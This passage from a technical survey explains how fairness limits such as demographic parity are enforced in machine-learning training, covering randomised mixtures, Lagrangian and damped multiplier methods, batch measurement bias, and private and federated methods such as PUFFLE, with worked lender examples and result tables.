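This function is a ramp. The lender always approves applicants with scores above ½, always rejects those with scores below −½, and decides randomly only in between. When the lender uses these approval probabilities, the surrogate disparity exactly equals the expected disparity, so limiting the surrogate to 0.05 also limits the expected disparity to 0.05.

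Because the ramp is not convex, Goh and colleagues replaced it with convex upper bounds that touched it at the current model's scores, solved the resulting easier problem, and repeated the process from the new model. No step can make the model worse or break the limits, but the result depends on the starting point and may not be the best available.

On Adult, they compared this method with the covariance limit of Zafar and colleagues, averaging over 100 runs. The randomised method was more accurate at any given ratio between men's and women's rates, and could reach ratios that the covariance limit could not. The requested ratio also predicted the ratio on test data well.

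In a second experiment, on a problem from Google, Goh and colleagues set limits on churn. On the training data, the randomised classifier's churn was extremely close to the limit, as the theory predicts. It was less close on test data, perhaps because the model had 30,000 parameters. They also used the same models without randomness, approving everyone with a score above zero. Except at the lowest setting, these fixed classifiers had much less churn than the limit allowed, and they were more accurate than the randomised ones.

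### A surrogate for one player only

Most models do not make ramp-shaped random decisions, so their training still needs a surrogate. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan observe that only the model player needs it. The model player needs the gradient of the disparity with respect to θ. The constraint player only checks whether the disparity is above or below δ, so it can use the true rates.

Their proxy-Lagrangian therefore gives the players different payoffs. For a single limit, with D_g as the surrogate and two weights that add up to 1,

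the model player minimises λ₀L + λ₁(D_g − δ),

the constraint player maximises λ₁(D − δ).

The constraint player moves weight from the loss to the limit when the true disparity is above δ, and moves it back when the true disparity is within δ, even if D_g is still above δ. This avoids much of the overshoot that a loose surrogate causes. The constraint player checks the true disparity at every update, whereas SearchFair checks it only between complete training runs.

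Finding an ordinary equilibrium of such a game can be extremely hard, so Cotter and colleagues settle for a weaker kind, in which the constraint player could not have done better by consistently replacing one of its choices with another. The resulting mixture comes close to meeting the true limits. Its loss is nearly as low as that of the best model that meets the *surrogate* limits, but that model may have a much higher loss than the best one that meets the true limits. The proof requires either a convex loss and convex surrogates or a procedure that can find the best model in each round, and neither condition holds for a neural network trained by gradient descent.

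### How many models the mixture needs

A long training run can produce hundreds of candidate models, too many to store and use. Cotter and colleagues show that with m limits, a mixture of at most m + 1 models is enough. Given candidates with losses L_t and disparities D_t, they choose probabilities p_t by solving a linear program:

minimise Σ p_t L_t, subject to Σ p_t D_t ≤ δ, Σ p_t = 1 and p_t ≥ 0.

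A linear program with T unknowns has a best solution at a corner, where T of the conditions hold exactly. One of these is that the probabilities add up to 1, and at most m are fairness limits. At least T − m − 1 therefore have the form p_t = 0, which leaves at most m + 1 models in use. With one limit on D, the lender needs no more than two models, as in the 70 to 30 example. The smaller mixture is at least as good on the training data as drawing equally from all the candidates, because the linear program also allows equal probabilities.

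They tested this on Adult with four limits, one each for women, men, Black people and white people. Among people who earned more than $50,000, each group's favourable prediction rate had to be at least 95% of the overall rate. The table shows the two groups that fell below this limit in the unconstrained model.

| Method | Models | Test error | Women, training | Women, test | Black people, training | Black people, test |
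|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1 | 14.2% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| Surrogate for both players | 100 | 16.3% | 113% | 114% | 121% | 126% |
| Same, reduced | 3 | 15.5% | 104% | 106% | 105% | 111% |
| Surrogate for model player only | 100 | 14.4% | 94.7% | 94.1% | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| Same, reduced | 3 | 14.2% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

With a surrogate for both players, the mixture overshot both limits and made more errors. With true rates for the constraint player, the reduced mixture met the limits exactly in training and had the same error rate as the unconstrained model. It fell slightly short of them on test data because it had no margin.

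Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, ran a larger comparison on seven datasets. Only one, a bank marketing dataset with five age groups, had a limit on demographic parity. No group's rate of positive predictions could be more than two percentage points above the overall rate. The next table gives the excess for the most favoured group, in percentage points.

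| Method | Excess, training | Excess, test | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 4.0 | 3.5 | 9.4% |
| Surrogate for both players, all models | 0.2 | 0.2 | 11.2% |
| Surrogate for model player only, all models | 2.0 | 1.7 | 9.5% |
| Same, reduced mixture | 2.0 | 2.2 | 9.5% |
| Same, best single model | 2.0 | 1.6 | 9.3% |

In these figures, the proxy-Lagrangian's disparity was very close to the requested tolerance. It did less well on Adult, under limits similar to those in the earlier experiment. There the reduced mixture exceeded the limit by 0.018 in training and by 0.056 on test data, about the same as the unconstrained model. Some of the groups were small. For example, the training data included only 345 Black people with high incomes. Across all seven datasets, Cotter and colleagues found that using true rates for the constraint player generally helped in training, but considered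 the evidence on test data inconclusive.

### What a user sets

Fairlearn includes the reductions approach as `ExponentiatedGradient`. The user supplies a learning algorithm, a type of constraint such as demographic parity, and two numbers that are easy to confuse. Fairlearn's *Mitigation* explains that `difference_bound` is the permitted gap between each group's rate and the overall rate, which is c in the limits above. According to the release notes in Fairlearn's *v0.5.0*, `eps` sets B, the bound on the multipliers, and so controls how far the result may exceed the limit; a smaller `eps` means a larger B.

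A lender that enters its δ of 0.05 as the `difference_bound` may therefore get a disparity of 0.10. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) warns that the version in AIF360, another fairness toolkit, can also allow a difference between two groups of twice the number entered. Entering δ/2 is safe for any number of groups. With two groups, the lender can enter δ multiplied by the larger group's share, which is 0.04 if that group makes up 80% of applicants.

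Fairlearn is still actively maintained. The *fairlearn* page on piwheels lists version 0.13.0 in October 2025 and version 0.14.0 in June 2026. For large models, storage may be a bigger concern than software support, because the exponentiated-gradient method has to keep all its intermediate models to make predictions (*FIFA*, 2022).

Cotter and colleagues released code for the proxy-Lagrangian in 2018 as part of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. It later became a separate package, TensorFlow Constrained Optimization. The user specifies which rates to limit, on which groups and by how much, and chooses learning rates for the two players. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the package in 2026, so a lender should check that it runs with a current version of TensorFlow before relying on it.

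Cotter and colleagues advise users, from experience, to limit differences more often than ratios. A ratio limit permits a larger gap when rates are higher, so training may loosen the limit by raising everybody's rate. They also prefer to compare each group with the whole population rather than with another group, because limits based on little data are more likely to lead to overfitting. A lender that compares groups with the whole population has to convert δ, as in Fairlearn.

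### Leaving decisions to chance

Randomised classifiers can treat identical applicants differently. In the 70 to 30 example, an applicant whom only the second model would approve has a 30% chance of a loan. If the lender made a new draw for each application, that applicant would have an 83% chance of at least one approval in five applications. Cotter and colleagues add that randomised classifiers take more memory, are harder to test and debug, and may feel less fair even when they improve the fairness measure.

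The objection applies only to people on whom the models disagree. Moving from rates of 40% and 28% to 35% and 33% changes at least 5% of decisions in each group. If it changes no more than that, the other 95% of applicants get the same answer whichever model the lender draws. A fixed threshold also separates people who are almost identical, but it lets the lender give a rejected applicant a reason other than a random draw.

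One remedy is to fix each person's draw in advance. A hash function can turn an applicant's details into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but never changes, and the lender can use the first model whenever the number is below 0.7. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019) study how closely such fixed rules can imitate a randomised classifier in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*. According to a reviewer's summary from NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, the fixed versions performed close to the randomised one.

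Hashing stops repeat applications from getting new draws, but a small change in someone's details can still change the result. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) notes that similar people typically get very different predictions under this kind of hashing. It proposes a hash that tends to give similar people the same draw, which also makes it harder for applicants to gain from small changes to their details.

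The simplest remedy is to use only one of the models, but this gives up the guarantee, which covers only the average of the mixture. In the lender's example, the first model's disparity is 0.02, three points lower than the limit of 0.05 requires, and the second model's is above the limit. A weighted vote also gives a disparity of 0.02, because the first model has 70% of the weight and so decides every vote.

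In practice, single models have often done as well as mixtures. Agarwal and colleagues tried a grid of multipliers and kept the single model with the best trade-off. This model sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities in training, but its test results were very close to those of the randomised classifier. The grid becomes too large as the number of groups grows. With four groups, the search already has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds.

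Cotter and colleagues instead chose among the models from a single training run. They ranked the models by loss and by worst violation, scored each model by the worse of its two ranks, and picked the one with the best score. On all seven datasets, this model was at least as good as the reduced mixture on error, violation or both. Taking the last model was riskier, since it had higher error and a larger violation than the chosen model on four datasets.

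This ranking balances loss against violation, so it can select a model that exceeds the limit. A lender with a firm tolerance could discard every candidate whose measured disparity is above δ and take the most accurate of the rest. The lender would then know the chosen model's disparity on the data it measured, but there is no guarantee that any candidate will have a disparity close to δ or be as accurate as the mixture.

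## Enforcing a limit in neural networks

Storing and running a mixture of models is awkward when each one is a large neural network, so a lender usually wants a single network that meets the limit. Three features of network training make this hard. The loss is not convex in the parameters, so training can settle on a poor solution. The loss is also often not smooth, because many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, t), which has a corner at zero. Finally, each update uses a small random sample of the training data, called a batch, which gives only a rough estimate of the disparity.

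In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues report that no existing algorithm has a convergence guarantee for this full problem. Only three of the recent methods they reviewed allow inequality limits that the algorithm must estimate from samples. Their proofs assume a smooth loss, limits that are linear in the parameters, or restrictions on the corners, and ReLU networks generally break these assumptions.

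### Measuring disparity on a batch

Suppose a lender's network approves 40% of group A and 35% of group B, so D is exactly at the tolerance of 0.05. If a batch contains four people from group B, their approval rate in that batch can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Even if group A's rate in the batch is exactly 40%, the measured gap is 0.40, 0.15, −0.10, −0.35 or −0.60. Weighted by their probabilities, these gaps average 0.05, the true gap, but their absolute values average 0.21.

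| Group B members in the batch | Average gap | Average size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

More batches do not remove this bias, because errors in both directions make the gap look larger. If the algorithm adds η(|D| − δ) to the multiplier after each batch with four group B members, the multiplier rises by 0.16η on average, even though the model already meets the limit. Training then pushes the disparity well below the tolerance. Squaring the gap causes the same problem, because the average of the squares is the true square plus the variance of the measurement. If the algorithm instead enforces two one-sided limits, D ≤ δ and −D ≤ δ, it uses the signed gap, and most of the errors cancel as the multipliers accumulate them.

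A batch can also miss a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the data, about 19% of batches of 32 people will contain none of its members. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) ignore the limit on any batch that contains only one group. Kliachkin and colleagues draw equal numbers from every group when they estimate their limits. This does not distort D, because the expected approval rate within a group does not depend on how many of its members are in the sample. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) update the multipliers only once per pass through the data, using the exact disparity over the whole training set. The multipliers then react more slowly but without sampling noise.

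*FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reduces disparity by changing the makeup of training batches. After each pass through the data, it measures the current model's disparity and adjusts the next batches to counteract it. For demographic parity, it changes the mix of favourable and unfavourable outcomes within each group. An engineer only has to replace the line of code that selects batches. However, the method minimises disparity instead of holding it to a stated δ, and its convergence proof does not cover non-convex models.

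### Steadier multipliers

Plain multiplier updates can overshoot. In the lender's worked example, D fell to 0.042 before it returned to 0.05. A network's training may stop during such a swing.

The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic term to steady the process. For the limit D ≤ δ, a common version works as follows:

1. Train the model for a while to reduce L + max(0, λ + ρ(D − δ))²/(2ρ), where ρ is a positive number.
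2. Measure D and replace λ with λ + ρ(D − δ), or with zero if that is negative.
3. Raise ρ if the violation is not shrinking fast enough, and return to step 1.

In step 1, the weight on disparity is max(0, λ + ρ(D − δ)), so it grows as soon as D rises, before the next multiplier update.

The quadratic term can also make it possible to reach a solution that no fixed penalty weight could produce. In the cosine problem with a limit of 0.6 and the true multiplier of 0.75, the penalised sum was highest at the constrained solution. The quadratic term bends the graph upwards around the limit, and when ρ is above 6.25 the constrained solution becomes the lowest point on the interval.

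In *AL-CoLe*, Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) prove that under certain conditions the models from successive rounds approach the constrained optimum, so a mixture is unnecessary. The conditions include nearly exact minimisation in every round. Their supporting results also assume twice-differentiable functions, which rules out ReLU.

They tested the method on COMPAS, limiting how much a prediction could change when they altered a person's recorded gender or race. Switching the gender changed 7.6% of the final model's predictions with the plain Lagrangian and 1.5% with the augmented version, which was also slightly more accurate. A random mixture of the plain method's models did about as well as the augmented method's single model, which suggests that the plain method did worse mainly because of the model it stopped at.

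Sohrabi and colleagues leave the objective alone and damp the multiplier instead, using a proportional-integral rule from control engineering. In its simplest form, the rule is

new λ = λ + κᵢe + κₚ(e − previous e),

where e is the current excess, D − δ, and a negative result becomes zero. The κᵢ term is the plain update. The κₚ term depends on how the excess is changing, so it holds λ back when the disparity is already falling. In the lender's example, with both constants at 5, D approaches 0.05 from above and never drops below it.

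| Update | D with plain updates | D with damped updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.054 |
| 8 | 0.046 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Sohrabi and colleagues found a similar difference in an image network when they limited the active share of each layer to 30%. Plain updates left the layers between 5 and 28 points below the limit. Damped updates kept them between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and raised test accuracy from 84.1% to 86.2%. Resetting the multiplier to zero whenever the model meets the limit also prevents most overshoot, but a noisy measurement can trigger the reset by mistake.

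Sohrabi and colleagues also limited approval rates directly, in a network with two hidden layers trained on Adult. They divided people into ten groups by race and gender and required every group's rate to equal the overall rate. Without constraints, the largest deviation was 20 percentage points. Plain and damped updates both reduced it to about 1.7 points, but damped updates did so faster and with higher training accuracy (92.4% versus 89%). Damped updates needed a moving average of past violations, because the κₚ term otherwise amplified the noise. A deviation of 1.7 points still allows two groups to differ by up to 3.4 points. The researchers suspect that they could not get closer to zero because different batches pull the model in different directions.

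A lender can use these methods without programming them from scratch. *Cooper* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library for PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. The library includes the augmented Lagrangian, damped updates and the proxy-Lagrangian. The user writes a function that returns the loss and how much the model exceeds each limit, and the library updates the multipliers. Gallego-Posada and colleagues modelled Cooper on TensorFlow Constrained Optimization, which they say is no longer actively maintained.

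### Methods without an adjustable penalty

The switching subgradient method never combines the loss and the limit. At each update it does the following:

1. Estimate on a batch how far the model exceeds the limit.
2. If the excess is below a small allowance, take a step that reduces the loss.
3. Otherwise, take a step that reduces the excess, ignoring the loss.

The allowance shrinks during training, and the method returns a model drawn at random from the later updates. The balance between reducing the loss and meeting the limit depends on the sizes of the two kinds of step. When Kliachkin and colleagues cut the step size for the limit from 0.05 to 0.025, the validation loss fell from 0.626 to 0.469, but the average violation rose from zero to 0.018.

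The stochastic ghost method plans each step with the loss and the limit both in view:

1. Approximate the loss and the limits by straight lines around the current parameters, using a batch.
2. Find the best short step for the approximated loss that also keeps the approximated limits. Loosen the limits if no step can satisfy them.
3. Repeat this on several batches, combine the resulting steps, and move part of the way along the combined step.

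The third stage is needed because the best step for a small batch is not, on average, the best step for the full data. The method starts with the step for a single case and adds a correction. To get the correction, it draws a batch of random size, computes the step for the whole batch, subtracts the average of the steps for its two halves, and divides the result by the probability of drawing that size. On average, the correction equals the difference between the single-case step and the full-data step. But dividing by a small probability occasionally produces a very large correction, which makes training noisy.

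### The benchmark on census data

Kliachkin and colleagues compared these methods on American census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. Their first task used data on 17,917 people in Oklahoma, where 30.8% of the white group and 20.7% of the non-white group earned more than that. They trained a network with two hidden layers, without race as an input, on 80% of the data and kept 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

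They limited the gap between the two groups' average losses to 0.005 instead of limiting approval rates, because the loss changes continuously with the parameters. They tested the augmented Lagrangian, a smoothed version that also keeps the parameters near a moving average of their past values, and the ghost and switching methods. The baselines were unconstrained training and a penalty on the gap in accuracy. The table gives averages over ten runs. The parity measure is the average distance of the groups' favourable prediction rates from their mean. For two groups, this is half of D.

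| Method | Parity measure, training | Parity measure, test | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.095 | 0.098 | 20.9% |
| Accuracy penalty | 0.091 | 0.091 | 21.1% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.083 | 0.058 | 24.4% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.074 | 0.083 | 22.3% |
| Stochastic ghost | 0.082 | 0.086 | 23.9% |
| Switching subgradient | 0.096 | 0.103 | 21.2% |

By this definition, D on the test data was about 0.20 without constraints, and 0.12 and 0.17 with the two augmented Lagrangian methods. Those two methods ranked in the opposite order on the training data, so the figure of 0.058 is weak evidence that the simpler one is better.

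The switching method met the limit on losses more closely than any other method, yet its disparity on test data was slightly higher than that of unconstrained training. Limiting losses therefore gave only loose control over disparity. If a model gives everyone's true outcome a probability of 0.9, everyone has a loss of 0.11 and the gap in losses is zero. But the model predicts a high income for 30.8% of white people and 20.7% of non-white people, so D is 0.10. A lender with a tolerance for D has to limit D or a close surrogate rather than losses.

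### How the penalties compared

The second task used records from Virginia, divided into five groups by marital status. Each group's average loss had to be within 0.05 of the mean of the five averages. The unconstrained network exceeded this limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. Kliachkin and colleagues compared three constrained methods with a penalty on the same differences in loss. The penalty's results on validation data follow.

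| Penalty weight | Loss | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.030 |
| 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.000 |

Only a narrow range of penalty weights met the limit, or nearly met it, without raising the loss more than necessary. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian had an average violation of 0.000 at all four combinations of step sizes tested, with losses between 0.530 and 0.542. It was therefore easier to tune than the penalty, but its losses were higher than the penalty's 0.512 at a weight of 0.4.

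With a penalty weight of 0.4, the network met all five limits on the training data but eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on the test data. The three constrained methods stayed within the limits. Kliachkin and colleagues still judged the penalty and the constrained methods comparable in overall performance.

In Oklahoma, the validation loss was even more sensitive to the weight of the accuracy penalty. Raising the weight from 2 to 3 increased the loss from 0.421 to 0.539, and a weight of 4 increased it to 0.676, close to the untrained network's loss of about 0.7.

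### Requested and achieved levels in 2026

Recent work on larger networks mostly limits quantities other than approval rates. *Constraint-Aware Influence Estimation in Deep Constrained Learning* (2026) trains a large image network to predict gender on FairFace, a set of 108,501 photographs, while limiting the gaps in loss between seven racial groups. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* describes a network layer that enforces limits on average outputs. Its guarantee does not cover approval rates, because these depend on a step function, which is not convex.

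*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) applies a demographic parity limit to language models. The limit is imposed while training a reward model, which scores responses so that developers can steer a language model towards the ones people prefer. The average probability that the reward model ranks two responses as a human did must be similar across demographic groups. To save computation, the method compares every group with one reference group. If each comparison has a tolerance of 0.05, two of the other groups can differ by up to 0.10.

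The limit reduced the gap by 0.55 for a reward model based on Gemma-2-2b, by 0.21 for Phi-3-Mini and by 0.26 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. On a census employment dataset, the gap fell from 0.037 to 0.007. These figures are good evidence that the method reduces disparity, but they don't show how closely it matches a requested level. Choi and colleagues state that their smooth limit is an upper bound on the true violation. This is not true in general, because average probabilities can be close while the decisions differ widely.

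Rivas and Frank do report requested and achieved levels, though for small models. They trained logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 64 units on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They used adversarial training, which means training on inputs repeatedly altered to make the model fail. Their limit τ applies to the square of the gap in average predicted probabilities, so the gap must be at most √τ. They enforced the limit with a multiplier and a one-sided quadratic penalty. Among the models that met the limit on validation data, they kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The table compares √τ with D on unaltered test data, averaged over three runs.

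| Limit on the gap in probabilities | D, logistic regression | D, network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.158 | 0.147 | 0.150 |
| 0.141 | 0.121 | 0.128 |
| 0.122 | 0.091 | 0.100 |
| 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.079 |
| 0.071 | 0.013 | 0.041 |

Without the limit, adversarial training left D at about 0.18 in both models. With it, average D was below the requested limit at every setting. The network's D was within one percentage point of the loosest limit but three points below the tightest, and logistic regression's was almost six points below. From the loosest limit to the tightest, the network's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on high and low earners, fell from 76.4% to 69.9%. A lender that wanted a D of 0.07 could have set a looser limit and kept some of that accuracy. Rivas and Frank stress that their limit guarantees nothing about D, so the lender would have to find the right setting by trial,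 as with the covariance limit.

The gap narrowed mostly because the network made fewer favourable predictions for men. At the middle limit, the share of men who received a favourable prediction fell from 26.7% to 20.3%, while the share of women rose from 8.4% to 10.3%. Among people who earned more than $50,000, the network had previously identified men more often than women by 8.7 percentage points, but under the limit it identified women more often by the same margin.

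## Reaching a target disparity in private and federated training

So far, the lender has held all its records in one place and could measure disparity on them as often as it liked. But banks and hospitals often cannot pool their records, and a trained model can leak details about the people in its training data. Federated and private training are the usual remedies for these problems, but they make disparity harder to measure, and so make it harder to train a model to a limit on it.

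### Split data and private data

Federated learning lets several participants, called clients, train one model without pooling their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each trains it for a few steps on its own records and returns the new parameters. The server then averages these, giving more weight to clients with more records.

Disparity in the whole population can differ sharply from disparity at each client. Suppose two banks use the same model:

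| | Men approved | Women approved | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 0 |
| Bank 2 | 2 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 0 |
| Both banks | 74 of 100 | 26 of 100 | 0.48 |

Suppose two banks each approve men and women at equal rates, but most women apply to the bank that approves few people and most men apply to the other. Women are then approved less often overall, yet a server that averaged the two banks' gaps would get zero. The server needs the figures for each group, which is why the one in *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization* (2026) combines the groups' average predictions before it checks them against a tolerance of 0.05.

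Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Adding or removing that person's record can change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. This factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 148 when ε is 5, so a smaller ε protects people better.

The standard private training method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each person, clips any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise to the total. This works for the training loss because it is an average over people. Disparity is harder to split into one term per person, because the effect of one approval depends on how many members of that person's group are in the batch. Each measurement of disparity on private records also uses up some of the permitted privacy loss.

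### A fixed weight and withheld decisions

*Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier* (Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids that loss of privacy by measuring disparity on a public dataset. Its method, FairDP-SGD, trains on private records but adds a penalty, computed on the public data, for the largest gap between any group and everyone outside it. The public data don't have to include true outcomes. The penalty replaces the actual decisions with a steep softmax, which works like the steep sigmoid.

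FairDP-SGD keeps the penalty weight λ fixed throughout training, so to meet a stated limit it adds a filter when the model is in use. The filter keeps a running count of decisions for each group. Once a group has had a minimum number of decisions, the filter withholds any decision that would take the gap past the limit.

Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the model has so far approved 40 of 100 applicants in group A and 35 of 100 in group B. Approving one more person in group A would raise the gap to 0.056, so the filter withholds that approval. It would release a rejection in group A, because that narrows the gap. Near the limit, the filter therefore releases only rejections for group A and only approvals for group B.

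On UTKFace, a set of photographs, one FairDP-SGD model reached a disparity of 0.01 with an accuracy of 81.2%, but answered only 72% of queries. Another, with slightly weaker privacy, had a disparity of 0.10 and an accuracy of 81.3%, and answered 96% of queries. The filter therefore reduced the disparity mainly by leaving more queries unanswered. A lender whose model left 28% of applications unanswered would have to decide those some other way, and those decisions could increase the disparity again.

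The second method, FairPATE, also applies a limit during training. Many models, each trained on a separate part of the private data, vote on labels for public examples. The algorithm discards any label that would push the running disparity past the limit, and a final model learns from the rest. On UTKFace, FairPATE reached 83.8% accuracy and answered 78% of queries at a disparity of 0.01.

### How PUFFLE adjusts the weight

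Corbucci and colleagues built PUFFLE on FairDP-SGD. They considered a public dataset that resembles the clients' records unrealistic, so each client measures disparity on its own training batches. The user gives a target disparity, δ, and in the adjustable version each client works out its own λ. The client updates the model with

(1 − λ) × (gradient of the loss) + λ × (gradient of the disparity).

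At λ = 0 the client ignores disparity, and at λ = 1 it ignores the loss. After each batch, it updates λ in three steps:

1. Measure the batch's disparity, add random noise for privacy, and subtract δ to get the excess e.
2. Replace the momentum term v with mv + e, where m is a number below 1, so that earlier excesses still count but fade.
3. Replace λ with λ + ρv, where ρ is a step size, and move the result to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range.

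Suppose the target is 0.06, m is 0.9 and ρ is 0.5, with no noise and with λ and v starting at zero.

| Batch | Disparity | Excess e | Momentum term v | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.110 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.189 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.160 | 0.230 |

In the third batch, the disparity is below the target, but λ still rises by 0.08 because v carries the earlier excesses forward. Momentum smooths noisy measurements, but it can push disparity well below the target.

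The way λ restarts can have the same effect. It begins at 0 in the first round, when the untrained model's predictions are random. At the start of each later round, a client measures the new model's disparity on its own training data and sets λ to 0 if the disparity is within the target and to 1 if it is not. A client that starts at 1 does nothing to improve its predictions until the disparity on a batch is below the target, which can take longer than it should because small batches tend to exaggerate disparity.

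Some clients have records for only one group, so they cannot compute a gap. PUFFLE therefore has each client report how many people in each group received the favourable prediction. The clients report their group sizes once, at the beginning. The server adds up the counts and sends back the overall rates. A client with no men, for example, then uses the overall rate for men.

Clients add noise to their gradients, disparity measurements and counts, and the three privacy losses add up to the total ε. Each client adds its own noise so that it does not have to trust the server, but this requires more noise overall than if a trusted server added it once. Corbucci and colleagues set the noise on the disparity measurements by assuming that one person could change the result by as much as 1. That noise can easily be larger than an excess of 0.11.

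### Requested and achieved disparity

Corbucci and colleagues tested PUFFLE on three tasks, with sex as the sensitive attribute. A small image network predicted whether people in CelebA photographs were smiling, and simpler models predicted who had high salaries in Dutch and American census data. The researchers divided CelebA and the Dutch data among 150 clients, then removed one sex, or one combination of sex and outcome, from the data of half the clients. The American data was already divided into 51 clients, the 50 states and Puerto Rico.

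For each target, an automated search looked for the settings with the highest validation accuracy and rejected any whose validation disparity exceeded the target. The researchers then retrained the model five times on the training and validation clients together and tested it on separate clients. The table gives the averages at the stricter of two privacy levels for each dataset.

| Data | Target | D, fixed λ | Accuracy, fixed λ | D, adjustable λ | Accuracy, adjustable λ |
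|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ε = 5 | 0.04 | 0.040 | 77.5% | 0.040 | 68.3% |
| | 0.06 | 0.048 | 63.5% | 0.065 | 67.1% |
| | 0.09 | 0.102 | 77.4% | 0.085 | 80.7% |
| | 0.12 | 0.118 | 83.0% | 0.103 | 81.5% |
| | 0.15 | 0.107 | 83.9% | 0.092 | 81.5% |
| Dutch census, ε = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.050 | 64.4% | 0.047 | 63.3% |
| | 0.08 | 0.014 | 61.5% | 0.097 | 71.1% |
| | 0.12 | 0.119 | 71.4% | 0.104 | 70.3% |
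| | 0.18 | 0.190 | 78.4% | 0.170 | 76.4% |
| | 0.22 | 0.185 | 77.1% | 0.179 | 75.6% |
| US income, ε = 1 | 0.06 | 0.055 | 77.6% | 0.067 | 77.1% |
| | 0.09 | 0.061 | 77.1% | 0.050 | 77.2% |
| | 0.12 | 0.112 | 77.6% | 0.062 | 77.3% |
| | 0.17 | 0.128 | 78.0% | 0.082 | 76.4% |
| | 0.20 | 0.193 | 78.1% | 0.055 | 77.5% |

The models trained without privacy or a limit on disparity had a disparity of 0.17 and an accuracy of 90.8% on CelebA, 0.25 and 81.0% on the Dutch data, and 0.24 and 78.2% on the income data.

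Corbucci and colleagues conclude that test disparity came close to the target in a range of settings. Average disparity usually stayed within the target. Counting both privacy levels and both versions, it exceeded the target in 4 of 20 private settings on CelebA and in 3 of 20 on each of the Dutch and income datasets. The largest excess was 0.017.

A single run can miss the target by more than the average of five runs does, and a lender would normally train its model only once. With a target of 0.06 on CelebA, the adjustable version averaged a disparity of 0.065, with a standard error of 0.015. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.03 between runs, so a single model could easily have a disparity of 0.03 or 0.10.

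The final disparity was often far below the target. On CelebA with a target of 0.15, the adjustable version of PUFFLE ended at 0.092 with an accuracy of 81.5%. Private training with no disparity limit gave a disparity of 0.151 and an accuracy of 87.4%, so PUFFLE lost six points of accuracy when meeting the target required almost no change. On the income data, a target of 0.20 produced a disparity of 0.055. That overshoot reduced accuracy only a little, because accuracy on this task hardly depended on disparity.

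Privacy noise cannot be the whole explanation, since some of the worst misses came from training without it. On CelebA, a target of 0.06 gave a disparity of 0.003 and an accuracy of 62.9%. The stricter target of 0.04 gave a disparity of 0.026 and an accuracy of 71.4%, so a model more than eight points more accurate would also have met the 0.06 target. On the Dutch data, a target of 0.06 gave a disparity of 0.129, more than twice the limit, while a target of 0.12 gave 0.023. The search should have rejected the settings that led to 0.129. They may have passed because the final model was trained on a different set of clients.

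The paper reports a worst accuracy loss of 17% on CelebA, but its detailed results include larger losses. At a target of 0.04 and an ε of 5, the adjustable version's accuracy was more than 22 percentage points below the 90.8% baseline.

### Is an adjustable weight better?

The next table compares the two versions over all ten private settings for each dataset. Distance is the average absolute difference between the achieved disparity and the target.

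| Data | Above target, fixed λ | Above target, adjustable λ | Distance, fixed λ | Distance, adjustable λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| Dutch census | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| US income | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.026 | 0.064 |

The adjustable version was no closer to the target on the first two datasets and much further away on the third. The two versions' average accuracy differed by at most one percentage point on all three. Corbucci and colleagues call the versions comparable, but prefer the adjustable one because a target disparity is meaningful to users, unlike a penalty weight.

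That advantage was limited in these experiments because the user could set a target for either version, and the search rejected settings that missed it on the validation data. The adjustable version also still needed a search to find the momentum and step size. It might do better where a search is impractical, but Corbucci and colleagues did not test it with the same settings for every target.

### Disparity at each client

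The test figures above pool the counts from all the test clients, so a disparity within 0.04 overall does not mean that every client is within 0.04. This matters to a client that will use the model on its own customers. Corbucci and colleagues also plotted the disparity at each test client. With PUFFLE, more clients had small disparities and the largest disparity at any client fell, whether λ was fixed or adjustable.

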